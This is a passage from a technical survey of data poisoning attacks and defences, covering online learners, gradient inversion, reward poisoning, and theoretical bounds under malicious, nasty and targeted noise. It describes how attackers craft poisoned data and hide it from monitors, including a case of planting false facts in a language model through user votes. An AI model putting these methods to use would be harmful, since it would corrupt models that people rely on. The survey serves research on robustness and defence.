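Earlier work assumed an attacker with complete foresight. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) assumed that the attacker knows the whole stream, its order, the learner's settings and any defences. The attacker can therefore compute all the poison in advance, so the attack is fixed even though the learner trains on a stream. The attacker may change at most K samples and computes the gradients by differentiating through the sequence of updates, as in the back-gradient attack.

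An attacker who can change K samples must also choose where in the stream to change them. Wang and Chaudhuri tried three strategies on streams of 400 samples. One repeatedly alters the sample with the largest gradient, another looks for the best run of K consecutive samples, and the third changes a group of samples at the start and then others at regular intervals to reinforce the effect.

The best positions for poisoned samples depended on the attacker's goal and the learner's step size. If the attacker cared only about the final model and the step size was constant or shrank slowly, the first two strategies mostly changed samples near the end. In the one-point example, too, the poisoned point did the most damage when it came last. If the step size shrank quickly, in proportion to 1/t, the strategies changed samples near the beginning, because later ones could hardly move the model. Learners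 with quickly shrinking steps were also the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the model over many recent steps, so that no small group of samples has too much influence, but they did not test this defence.

Their attacks did more damage than a comparison attack that ignored the order of the stream. The comparison attack generated its points with the 2012 method of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov and put them at random positions. That method assumes a learner that trains on the whole dataset at once, so the difference reflects knowledge of the algorithm as well as knowledge of the order.

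### A critical attack strength

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, looked at an attacker who changes only labels and doesn't know the future. A "teacher" model supplies the correct label y, and a "student" model learns from the stream. The attacker has a target model that would give the label y* and shifts the label towards it:

$$y^{\dagger} = (1-a)\,y + a\,y^*.$$

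The label is clean at a = 0 and is the target's label at a = 1. The attacker's objective penalizes both the student's distance from the target and the size of a. A constant C sets the weight of the penalty for changing labels, so a low C means a strong attack.

For a linear model trained on very large batches, Margiotta and colleagues proved that the student ends up a fraction 1/(C + 1) of the way from the teacher to the target. In the label-lowering example above, C = 1 and w stopped halfway between 1 and 0. Suppose the target is instead the opposite of the teacher, and so misclassifies everything. As C falls towards 1, the student's weights shrink towards zero but its predictions keep the correct sign. Once C drops below 1, every prediction flips and accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. The weights change smoothly throughout, but someone monitoring only accuracy would get no warning before the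 flip.

This collapse depends on the attacker changing all the labels. If the attacker controls only a share ρ of each large batch, the student gets 1/(C/ρ + 1) of the way to the target. With ρ = 1%, accuracy collapses only if C is below 0.01. Because the student learns from the average, the attacker would also have to move each poisoned label more than 50 times as far as the target's label. A regression learner might accept such labels, but a classifier with two allowed labels would not.

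Small batches help the attacker if every label in a batch must shift by the same amount a. At C = 1, a greedy attacker moves the average student 75% of the way to the target when samples arrive one at a time, but only 55% of the way when they arrive in batches of ten. With single samples, the attacker can make large shifts where they are most useful. An attacker who chooses a separate value of a for each sample reaches 75% with any batch size.

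Margiotta and colleagues found that their greedy attacker did almost as well as a clairvoyant one, while the greedy attacker in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* had achieved almost nothing. Margiotta's attacker follows a different rule, which gives extra weight to the learner's distance from the target after the next update. The attacker tunes this weight beforehand on simulated streams. The right weight depends on how long a change to the model lasts. In the example with w, each update covers a tenth of the distance to the label, so the right weight is 10. A greedy attacker that minimises 10w² + u² brings w to 0.5, as the patient attacker does. It needn't plan many steps ahead, but it must know how quickly the learner forgets.

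The experiments confirmed the comparison with the clairvoyant attacker only for linear models and single-layer networks, because computing the clairvoyant attack was infeasible for larger models. On real images (the digits 1 and 7, and photographs of cats and dogs), accuracy collapsed beyond a critical attack strength for all four kinds of learner tested. In the two largest networks, only the last layer was trained during the attack.

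Attackers can also spread an attack over many steps to hide it. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) introduced *accumulative* poisoning, which uses a series of early samples to make the model more sensitive to one later batch. That batch then damages the model in a single update, before a monitor can step in. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that the attacker avoids conspicuous changes to any one sample by adapting the data to the model's current state.

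### When false gradients are no stronger than false data

In some systems, participants keep their own data and send only gradients to a central server, which returns the updated model after every round. A malicious participant can mount a gradient attack by sending a false gradient that doesn't come from any data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, for convex losses, data poisoning and gradient attacks can produce the same model. This holds even though a gradient attack seems much more powerful, since the attacker can send any numbers and adjust them each round.

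In this setting, each participant n has a personal model θ_n, and the server keeps a common model ρ. Training minimises each participant's loss plus a penalty, λ‖ρ − θ_n‖², that pulls the common model and the personal models together. Suppose ten honest participants have so much data that their models stay at 1, and an eleventh wants to bring the common model to 0. At ρ = 0, the honest participants' gradients add up to −20λ, so the attacker has to send +20λ to keep the common model there. An honest participant whose model was −10 would send this same gradient. The attacker can therefore produce it without falsifying any calculation, by training on a large dataset in which every label is −10 times the input.

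The general proof works the same way. If the attacker's gradients converge to a fixed value, some personal model would produce that value, and the learner would learn that model from some dataset. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes building this dataset backwards from the model, by generating random inputs and labelling them with the model.

The theorem requires convex losses, a constant step size and a learner that recovers any participant's model if that participant supplies enough data. It places no limit on how much data the attacker supplies. It also concerns only where training ends, so a gradient attack may still reach the same result faster. The dataset the attacker needs also depends on everyone else's data. In the example, the attacker must know about the ten models at 1 to choose −10, whereas a gradient attacker could keep adjusting the gradient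 until the common model reached 0. Feedback would then replace knowledge of the data, but it would not increase the damage the attacker could eventually do.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also found that removing the square from the penalty, which leaves λ‖ρ − θ_n‖, protects the common model. No participant can then pull it with a force greater than λ, however extreme their own model is. In the example, ten participants then keep the common model at 1 despite one attacker.

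### Turning a malicious gradient into images

The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned images could imitate false gradients there too. Their attacker sees the network's weights at every step and knows the optimiser and any filter. The attacker doesn't see the training batch but has other images from the same distribution. At each step:

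1. The attacker computes gradients on these other images at the network's current weights.
2. From these, the attacker works out a malicious gradient.
3. The attacker adjusts the pixels of some poisoned images until their gradient is as close as possible to the malicious one, keeping every pixel in the valid range.
4. The poisoned images join the batch, and the network takes a training step.

The third step, gradient inversion, comes from privacy research, where an attacker uses it to reconstruct someone's private images from the gradients they sent. In that setting a matching image certainly exists, because a real image produced the gradient, but a malicious gradient may not correspond to any image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, while the main network in these experiments had 1.6 million parameters, so most possible gradients can't be produced by any image.

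Bouaziz and colleagues tried three malicious gradients. Gradient ascent makes the batch's average gradient point the opposite way, and the orthogonal attack turns it by 90 degrees. "Little is Enough" starts with the average clean gradient and shifts each component by a few standard deviations or less, so that the result looks like ordinary variation between samples. Small shifts can matter because the average is often small compared with the variation. If a component has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, shifting it down by one standard deviation gives −0.9. When 10% of the batch has this value and the rest still averages 0.1, the batch's average becomes zero.

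When the attacker could send gradients directly, all three attacks reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing, with 1% of the batch malicious. Poisoned images were much less effective. Under plain SGD with 1% poison in every batch, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack slowed training slightly at most, but the Little is Enough attack made three of the four runs diverge, even though every poisoned sample was a valid image.

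The same attacks did far less damage when the learner used Adam, which rescales each update. The ranges in the table cover the three attacks.

| Poison in each batch | Best validation accuracy | Pass over the data at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 66.3–66.4% | 5–6 |
| 5% | 65.3–66.5% | 7 |
| 10% | 63.6–65.7% | 10–19 |
| 20% | 61.2–62.5% | 17–34 |

Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam's rescaling stops the weights from diverging as abruptly as they can under SGD. But Adam did not protect the network when the attacker sent false gradients directly, so the protection also depended on the attacker having to use images. On a small vision transformer trained with Adam, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack did reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing, but they needed much more poison.

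The table shows the best accuracy reached at any point in training, which is what a learner gets by saving the network with the best validation accuracy. This form of early stopping limited the damage under SGD as well, but with 1% poison even the best saved networks were significantly less accurate on average. Early stopping also requires clean validation data.

### Multi-Krum and limits on the images

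Bouaziz and colleagues also tested Multi-Krum, a gradient filter. It scores each gradient in a batch by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then averages only the gradients with the lowest scores. The learner has to choose in advance what share of malicious gradients the filter should tolerate, which was 10% in these tests.

With 5% poison, Multi-Krum let through 91% of the images made with Little is Enough but only about 0.03% or less of those made with the other two attacks. Little is Enough drastically reduced accuracy at this level. The attacker had used Multi-Krum's exact rule to choose how far to shift the gradient, so part of this success came from knowing the defence. Some attacks with a high pass rate did little damage. At 20% poison, twice what the filter was set to tolerate, at least 85% of the poisoned images got through under every attack. Overall, the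 filter made the network more robust but slightly reduced its clean accuracy.

Stricter limits on the images also weakened the attack. It worked best when pixels could take any value, less well when they had to stay in the normal range, and least well when every poisoned image had to be almost identical to a real one.

### Renewed poison and fixed poison

The 1% in these experiments is not comparable with 1% in a fixed attack. A fixed attacker who controls 1% of the data chooses those images once, and the learner sees each of them 50 times over 50 passes. Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker makes new images for every batch, which over 50 passes produces about half as many different poisoned images as there are clean ones. Every batch also contains poison made for the network's current weights, while a fixed attacker has to find images that remain harmful throughout training.

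The metagradient attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 14 points with 2.5% fixed poison and no feedback. Comparing this result with the three diverged runs doesn't show how much feedback helps the attacker, because the networks, optimisers and numbers of distinct poisoned images all differed. Bouaziz and colleagues call the difference between renewed and fixed poison a confounding factor and leave limits on the number of renewals to future work.

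An experiment to isolate the effect of feedback would need at least three attackers. The first two make new poison at every step, the first from the learner's real weights and the second from the weights of a simulated run with a different random seed. The third makes the best possible fixed poison. All three would face the same learner and have the same auxiliary data, permitted images, computing time and number of poisoned images per batch. The difference in damage between the first and second attackers would measure the value of feedback, and the difference between the second and third would measure the value of making new poison at every step.

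*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that gradient-inverted images can do damage even when the attacker does not change them during training. The attacks target networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit whose input is negative for every training sample passes back no gradient and may never recover. The attacker puts a local copy of the network into a state that favours such dead units, then uses gradient inversion to make images whose gradients match those computed in that state. The images then stay fixed while the learner shuffles them into its data and trains a new network from different starting weights.

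On MNIST, adding 200 such images to 60,000 clean ones reduced accuracy after five passes from about 96% to 86–88% in most tests. All 200 images in a test had the same label, and the result depended on which digit it was. Some networks recovered almost completely before the fifth pass. Adding 2,000 images spread over all ten labels did less lasting damage, and those networks also recovered. A network that stopped recognising one of the ten digits would lose about ten points of accuracy, but Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy. They ran each test once and compared it only with clean training, so it is unclear how much damage 200 ordinary mislabelled images would have done.

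Li and colleagues also tried an attack that changes only the order of the training data. The attacker knows the network's starting weights and picks the first 100 training samples one by one, simulating the effect of each candidate. Accuracy after five passes was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for the ordinary order. Each setting was run only once, so a difference this small could be due to chance. Reordering 50 samples did less damage than reordering 20.

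### Adaptive attacks on rewards

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, provides a closer comparison of attackers with and without feedback. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps a table Q of each action's estimated long-term value in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest value, but with probability ε it picks one at random. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who can change each reward by up to Δ and wants the agent to take particular actions in certain target states.

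A non-adaptive attacker chooses the change from the agent's current state, action and next state. An adaptive attacker also sees the agent's table Q. Both know the environment and the learning algorithm. Observing the agent during training gives the attacker information it could not calculate beforehand, because the agent's exploration is random.

Neither attacker can succeed if Δ is too small. Suppose the best action in every state is worth 1 more than any alternative, and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. If Δ is below 0.05, the agent eventually learns the correct behaviour despite the attack. If Δ is above 0.95, even a non-adaptive attack eventually succeeds.

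The non-adaptive attacker may have to wait a long time, however. In one example, the states form a line with the reward at the right-hand end, and the attacker wants the agent to walk left into the wall. The attacker changes the rewards according to a fixed rule and waits until the agent has wandered through every state and tried every action often enough. The waiting time can grow exponentially with the number of states. The adaptive attacker temporarily changes the rewards to lead the agent to one target state, teaches it the wrong action there, then leads it to the next. Zhang and colleagues proved that the expected number of steps before the agent adopts the attacker's policy for good is at most

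$$\frac{m}{1-\varepsilon}\left( k\,n\,H + \left(\frac{m}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k} D \right),$$

where n is the number of states, m is the number of actions, k is the number of target states, H is the maximum length of an episode and D is the longest expected journey between two states when the agent takes the best route. In environments like grids, this grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided k is small. The factor (m/ε)^k shows why k matters. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it is 20 for one target state and 8,000 for three.

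The adaptive attacker also needs a larger Δ than the non-adaptive one, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of feedback. The exponential time is an upper bound for one non-adaptive attack, and a better non-adaptive attack might be faster. However, Zhang and colleagues show that random exploration takes exponentially long in their example.

Attackers can do damage in reinforcement learning with much less information. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) presents attacks that require no knowledge of the agent's learning algorithm or how the environment works. By changing the rewards in a small fraction of the training steps, these attacks made agents learn poor behaviour under several modern algorithms. The attacker wants the agent to perform badly, which may be easier than teaching it a specific policy.

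### Attackers who see only outputs

Most outsiders can query a model but can't read its weights. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risks of attacks on machine learning, divides such attackers by whether they see the model's scores, such as "72% cat", or only its decisions, such as "cat". It also separates feedback during training from feedback after the model is deployed. Scores are more useful because they can show that a poisoned sample moved the model slightly in the direction the attacker wants, even if no decision changed. In the one-point example, the attacker found the filter's limit by checking only whether w had moved, but had only one number to search for. Testing each of an image's 3,072 values separately would take thousands of attempts, and the learner would have to update after each one.

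*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attacker with limited access to a language model that trains on its users' votes. The attacker wants to insert a false fact and can choose the prompts and vote on the answers, but the model writes the answers. The attacker therefore mainly uses prompts that get the model to output either what it has already learned or the false fact, and then votes for the false answer. The model's output is both feedback for the attacker and part of the next poisoned sample, so the attacker can reinforce only answers that the model already sometimes produces.

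## Proofs of how much damage injected samples can do

The experiments described so far don't show whether a better attack or a better learner would have changed the result. Theorists avoid this problem by proving how much damage some attacker can do to even the best learner, and how much the best learner can prevent.

### What the theorems claim

Most of these theorems build on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives samples from an unknown distribution and must find a rule that correctly labels most new inputs from the same distribution. The learner starts with a class of candidate rules, called hypotheses, such as all linear classifiers. In the realizable case, at least one hypothesis labels every input correctly. In the agnostic case, there may be no such hypothesis, so theorists measure the excess error, the learner's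 error minus that of the best hypothesis.

A lower bound is a proof that for every learner, some distribution and some adversary cause at least a certain error. An upper bound is a proof that some learner keeps the error below a certain level for every distribution and adversary. When the two bounds differ only by a constant factor, theorists know the optimal rate. An error "of order η" is at most a fixed multiple of η, but the multiple may be large.

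Some of the rates depend on how flexible the class of hypotheses is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that hypotheses in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that label a number positive if it lies above some threshold can label any single number either way. But given two different numbers, no threshold makes the smaller one positive and the larger one negative, so d = 1. For linear classifiers with k input values and an adjustable constant, d = k + 1.

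### Malicious noise

In 1985 Valiant added an adversary to his framework. In this model, called malicious noise, the adversary controls each sample with probability η, independently of the others, and can replace the samples they control with anything. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, but can't choose which samples they control.

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that if an attacker controls a fraction η of the training examples, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), or about 11% at η = 10%, for any but the most trivial concept classes. The proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart but that require different answers.

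Suppose a spam filter has to learn whether newsletters are spam, and newsletters make up 11.1% of all email. Either all of them are spam or none are. The adversary fills their 10% of the samples with newsletters that carry the wrong label. Genuine newsletters make up 11.1% of the other 90%, which is 10% of the total. Either way, the learner sees 10% newsletters labelled spam, 10% newsletters labelled legitimate and 80% other email. Whichever label it chooses for newsletters, it is wrong in one of the two situations, and more data doesn't help. In general, the genuine and false samples balance when newsletters make up a share ε of email with (1 − η)ε = η, which gives ε = η/(1 − η). (Kearns and Li use four kinds of input, because their learner requests positive and negative samples separately and must do well on both.)

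The limit applies to rules that always give the same input the same label. A filter that labeled each newsletter at random, with equal odds, would get only half of them wrong in either situation.

Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can come fairly close to this limit in the realizable case. Given enough samples, a hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest of them has error at most about 4η. The VC dimension affects how many samples the learner needs, but not this limit.

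Random label errors do much less harm than adversarial ones. If every label flips with the same probability, a learner with enough data can reach arbitrarily high accuracy for any probability below 50%, because the correct label stays in the majority for every kind of input. This fits the earlier finding that huge numbers of mislabelled images barely harmed networks trained on MNIST. An adversary can do more damage by concentrating false labels where they outnumber the correct ones.

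Learners that train on only one class are more vulnerable. Kearns and Li considered rules that classify an input as positive if it has all of certain attributes, chosen from a list of n. A learner that trains on only positive samples, or only negative ones, cannot reliably keep its error below (n − 1)η. With 21 attributes and η = 1%, this bound is 20%.

### Nasty noise

A stronger adversary sees the whole training sample before picking which examples to corrupt. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced this model in 2002 and called it nasty noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the lowest error a deterministic rule can guarantee against it is 2η, or 20% at η = 10%.

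The spam filter example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose newsletters now make up 20% of email. The adversary picks half of the newsletters in the sample, or 10% of the data, and flips their labels. The learner again sees equal numbers of newsletters with each label, but a wrong guess now misclassifies 20% of email. Under malicious noise, most of the samples the adversary gets to corrupt are other email, so most of the genuine newsletters remain unchanged.

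With unlimited computing time, a learner can therefore reach error of order η under either kind of noise. Blanc and colleagues studied efficient learners, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the learner must work for every distribution, nasty noise is hardly worse than malicious noise, because an efficient learner with error ε under malicious noise can be converted into one with error of about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise.

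If the learner knows the distribution of the inputs in advance, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. For any ratio r, Blanc and colleagues constructed a problem that an efficient learner can solve accurately with malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. The result relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist. The learner in this construction gets information about the attack from contradictory pairs, in which the same input appears with both labels, because at least one sample in each pair must come from the adversary. Any problem that a learner can solve under malicious noise while ignoring such pairs can also be solved efficiently under nasty noise at slightly less than half the rate.

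### Attackers who must use correct labels

In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017) studied p-tampering, in which an adversary controls each sample with probability p. The adversary may choose any input for those samples but must label it correctly. An attacker who uploads unusual but genuine photographs for someone else to label is in a similar position.

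In the realizable case, such an adversary cannot prevent learning for any p below 1 if it aims only to raise the overall error. The correct rule still fits every sample, so the learner can look for a hypothesis that fits them all. That hypothesis also fits the untouched samples, which are a random sample from the true distribution. At p = 90%, the learner needs roughly ten times as much data. Under malicious noise, by contrast, learning is impossible at 50%, because the adversary can make the labels no better than random guesses.

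Learning can fail, even with correct labels, if the adversary sees the samples before choosing which to replace. If newsletters make up 5% of email and the adversary can replace 5% of a filter's training samples, they can remove nearly every newsletter, so the filter has too few examples to learn how to classify them.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also constructed a targeted attack that works against any learner whose result on the target depends on the training sample. Each time a sample falls to the attacker, they estimate how a candidate replacement would affect the target if the remaining samples were clean, and favour replacements that make an error more likely. Let μ be the probability that a model trained on clean data gets the target wrong. The attack raises it by about

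$$\frac{p}{1 + p\mu - p}\;\mu(1-\mu).$$

For μ = 30% and p = 10%, the probability rises to about 32%. The guaranteed increase applies to every learner, but it is small, and it is zero if the clean model never gets the target wrong.

### Targeted attacks when a perfect hypothesis exists

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* that the classic noise models concern overall error. A targeted adversary sees the training set and the target input, then replaces up to a fraction η of the training examples. In theorems about this adversary, the error is the probability that the attack succeeds on a randomly chosen input. The adversary can prepare different poison for every input, so an error of 10% doesn't mean that any single poisoned dataset lowers accuracy by ten percentage points.

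*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that the optimal error in the realizable case is of order dη. To see why d matters, suppose there are ten rare kinds of email, each 0.1% of the total, and that the label of one kind reveals nothing about the others. An adversary with η = 0.1% can remove only about one kind from the training data. If they must choose it before knowing the target, they put 0.1% of all email at risk, but if they know the target, they can remove whichever kind it belongs to, so all ten kinds, or 1% of all email, are at risk.

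Hanneke and colleagues' learner limits the damage by splitting the data into about 7ηn parts, training a separate model on each part and taking a majority vote. With n = 100,000 samples and η = 0.1%, the adversary can replace 100 samples. The learner trains 700 models on about 143 samples each, so the adversary can corrupt at most 100 models. It can change a correct majority only if about 250 other models were already wrong about the target. Inputs that many models get wrong can be at most 2.8 times as common as the average model's errors. A good learner's error on 143 clean samples is of order d/143, or 7dη, so the final error is of order 20dη. Using fewer parts would make each model more accurate but would let the adversary corrupt a larger share of the votes.

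A vote among linear classifiers is usually not a linear classifier. For learners that must output a single linear classifier, Hanneke and colleagues could guarantee only an error of order d³η, and the true rate is an open problem.

### The poisoned coin

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that when no hypothesis is perfect, the optimal excess error rises to order √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof starts with a single input whose label is a coin toss. The learner sees n tosses and must predict one more. The adversary also sees that extra toss and may then alter a share η of the training tosses.

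A learner that predicts whichever side came up more often does badly under attack. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000. An adversary who can alter 100 tosses can therefore almost always produce the wrong majority, which makes the learner wrong about 98% of the time instead of 50%. Hanneke and colleagues had shown that every deterministic learner has a similar weakness, so a learner must make some random choices to avoid it.

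Randomness helps, but only up to a point. For η = 1%, the argument goes as follows.

1. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after training on clean tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.
2. At p = 0.6, predicting tails instead of heads raises the error from 0.4 to 0.6. If the learner does this more than a quarter of the time, its excess error is above 0.05 without any attack. To avoid that, it needs F(0.6) of at least 0.75 and, by the same reasoning, F(0.4) of at most 0.25.
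3. F therefore rises by at least 0.5 between p = 0.4 and p = 0.6. Divide this range into ten steps of 0.02. In at least one of them, F rises by 0.05 or more.
4. The adversary picks a coin whose p lies in the middle of that step. If the extra toss is heads, they turn some heads in the training data into tails, so that the data look as if p were 0.01 lower. If it is tails, they make p look 0.01 higher. Either change affects about 1% of the tosses.
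5. The learner is now less likely to predict heads when the answer is heads, and more likely when it is tails. Its excess error is at least half the rise in F, or 0.025.

For a general η, the range runs from ½ − √η to ½ + √η and contains 1/√η steps of width 2η. F rises by at least √η/2 in one of these steps, so the excess error is at least √η/4. The constant is slightly worse in the full proof because the number of tosses the adversary must alter varies by chance and may exceed the budget. If a learner's predictions switch abruptly from tails to heads, the adversary can easily push it across the switch, but a learner that switches gradually makes more mistakes on clean data.

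A learner can match this rate by picking about 1/η tosses at random and following their majority. In the example with 10,000 tosses, the learner would use about 100, of which about one is poisoned. The attack then raises the learner's error on a fair coin from 50% to about 58%, rather than 98%.

With d coins, each coin accounts for 1/d of the data. The adversary can make all its changes to the target's coin and so alter a share dη of its tosses, which raises the bound from √η to √(dη). This step fails if the learner can work out one coin's bias from the others, so the adversary in the proof draws each bias independently at random.

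For general classes, the learner in Chornomaz and colleagues' proof picks a hypothesis at random, favouring those with low training error. Given m hypotheses, it picks h with probability proportional to e^(−tL(h)), where L(h) is the training error of h. Altering a share η of the samples changes each L(h) by at most η, which changes a prediction with probability at most 4tη. Picking at random also adds at most (log m)/t to the training error, because the learner sometimes picks a hypothesis that is not the best. Choosing t to balance these two effects gives an excess error of order √(η log m), and a further step replaces log m with d, up to a logarithmic factor. The same rate holds even against an adversary who sees the learner's random choices.

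For d = 10 and η = 0.001, and leaving constants aside, the error is 0.01 when a perfect hypothesis exists, and the excess error is 0.1 when none does (the agnostic case). Reducing η a hundredfold divides the error by 100 but the excess error only by 10. Without the constants, these figures show only how the damage grows. With the constants that Chornomaz and colleagues proved, the lower bound for the agnostic case is 0.0028 and the upper bound is about 20, which is uninformative because an error cannot exceed 1. For d = 10, their upper bound drops below 1 only when the adversary controls fewer than about one sample in two million.

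### How far the limits apply to real learners

The upper bounds apply to the best learner, and a learner used in practice may do far worse. In the one-point example, if the attacker could choose any label, a single point could move the least-squares fit to any value. The metagradient attack also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several times the fraction of the data that was poisoned.

The lower bounds depend on distributions that theorists chose for their difficulty. The newsletters had to make up exactly the right share of email, and the coin's bias had to suit the learner under attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues call such distributions "pathological". An attacker may achieve much less on easier data. For example, no small attack could do much damage on the images of 1s and 7s when the learner's training data was filtered.

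Rates that grow with d are also of little use for models with many parameters. A linear spam filter for the Enron data, with 5,116 word counts, has d = 5,117. If the attacker replaces one of the 4,137 training emails, dη is above 1. The filter may be much harder to attack than this value suggests, but the theorem can't prove it.

Many of the optimal learners are also impractical. Finding the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements may require checking every hypothesis. Kearns and Li found efficient optimal learners for some classes, such as rules that depend only on how many attributes are present. For rules that require all of certain attributes, they proved that any efficient learner that is restricted to such rules and approaches the optimal noise tolerance would also lead to a better approximation method for set cover, a well-known hard problem. The number of samples needed can also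 be impractically large. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that, close to the highest tolerable noise rate, a learner that minimises disagreements needs on the order of dε/Δ² samples, where Δ is the distance from that rate. For d = 10, a target error of 10% and η = 9%, that is about 1.2 million samples. Another method needs far fewer for at least one kind of class.

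### Defences that certify a limit on the damage

The voting method of Hanneke and colleagues is practical with ordinary learners, and it can produce a certificate for each prediction. A certificate is a number of samples that an attacker could replace without changing that prediction. Each sample belongs to only one part of the data, so replacing it affects at most one model. If a models vote for the winning label and b vote against it, the prediction is safe against

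$$\frac{a-b}{2} - 1$$

replacements. With 100 models and a vote of 80 to 20, that is 29, since 29 corrupted models would still leave a majority of 51 to 49. The learner can calculate this from data that may already contain poison. If the attacker replaced no more than 29 samples, the prediction is the same as it would have been on the clean data.

The certificate makes no assumption about the distribution or about what the attacker knows, so it holds even if the attacker has the algorithm, the data, the seed and the target. It does assume that the attacker can replace only a limited number of samples and cannot disturb how the data is divided. If the learner cuts the data into consecutive blocks, inserting one sample at the start shifts every later sample and can change every block. Assigning each sample to a part by its content avoids this, because an inserted sample then affects only one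 part. Hanneke and colleagues credit Levine and Feizi (2020) with a deterministic method that also covers samples an attacker adds or removes.

A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the poison did not change the prediction. Balcan and colleagues studied the harder problem of certifying that a prediction is correct despite the attack.

The size of the parts limits how many replacements the method can certify. Even a unanimous vote among t models certifies fewer than t/2 replacements, so to withstand a poisoned share η, each part can contain at most about 1/(2η) samples. That is 50 samples per model for η = 1%, and 20 images, or two for each of the ten classes, for the 2.5% in the CIFAR-10 attack. A model may learn to recognise simple digits from so few examples, but would learn little about colour photographs. With 250 parts of 200 images each,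 the method could certify at most 124 replacements among 50,000 images, or about 0.25%, and fewer whenever the models disagree.

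## Proofs of what the attacker gains from seeing the data, the seed or the model

The adversaries in the previous section's theorems know a great deal, but the theorems don't show which part of that knowledge lets them do the damage. To find out, theorists compare two adversaries who differ in one piece of information and ask how well the best learner can do against each.

### Seeing the training sample

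A sample-adaptive adversary sees the training sample before corrupting it, while a sample-oblivious adversary must choose the corruption beforehand. Suppose both may replace a share η of the data. The adaptive adversary sees the n clean samples and changes up to ηn of them, as in nasty noise. The oblivious adversary instead changes the distribution the samples come from, moving at most η of the probability, and the learner draws its n samples from the result. The oblivious adversary knows the true distribution and the learning algorithm, but not which samples the learner will draw.

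Against some learners, an adversary that sees the samples can do far more than one that doesn't. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, describe a learner that counts the heads in a series of fair coin tosses and answers yes if the number is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 tosses, it answers yes about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary can make the coin slightly unfair, but the count still typically varies by about 50 in either direction, so its last two digits stay almost random. An adaptive adversary can count the heads first and then get a yes every time by changing at most 50 tosses, or 0.5% of the data.

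The learner can remove this advantage by subsampling. It collects a million tosses but counts the heads in only 10,000 of them, which it picks at random after the adversary has finished. The adversary may now change 5,000 tosses, but chance again moves the count in the sample by about 50, so the adversary can't control the count's last two digits.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that an adaptive adversary can do essentially no more than an oblivious one to a statistical query learner, which uses only averages over the data, such as the share of emails that are spam and contain the word "credit". Such a learner therefore doesn't need subsampling. For other learners, they proved that subsampling works against an adversary who adds samples, and conjectured that it works against other corruptions too. They also showed that if any redesign of a learner neutralises the adaptive adversary using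 m samples, subsampling does so from a sample of order m².

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved the general case, which covers deletions, changed labels and replacements. Take a learner that withstands the oblivious adversary with n samples. To withstand the adaptive one, it collects

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln k)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

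samples and trains on n of them, picked at random. Here k is the number of values that a corrupted sample can take, counting the original, and ε is the accuracy of the match. For any yes-or-no test of the trained model, such as whether it gets a certain input wrong, the highest probability of a yes that the adaptive adversary can achieve is within ε of the highest that the oblivious adversary can.

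For n = 100, ε = 0.1 and an adversary who can only flip labels between two classes (k = 2), the bound is about 5×10¹¹ samples if the unstated constant is 1. If the adversary can replace a CIFAR-10 image with any other, ln k is about 17,000 and the bound rises to 3×10²⁰.

### Why training on a random part works

Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin and the adversary can change half of them. An adaptive adversary can flip whichever side came up less often, so the learner gets either all heads or all tails, with equal probability. No single oblivious adversary can produce this, because the tosses would then be independent. But one oblivious adversary can make every toss heads and another can make every toss tails, and choosing between them at random has the same effect as the adaptive attack. The success rate of the random choice is the average of their two success rates, so at least one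 of them does as well as the adaptive adversary.

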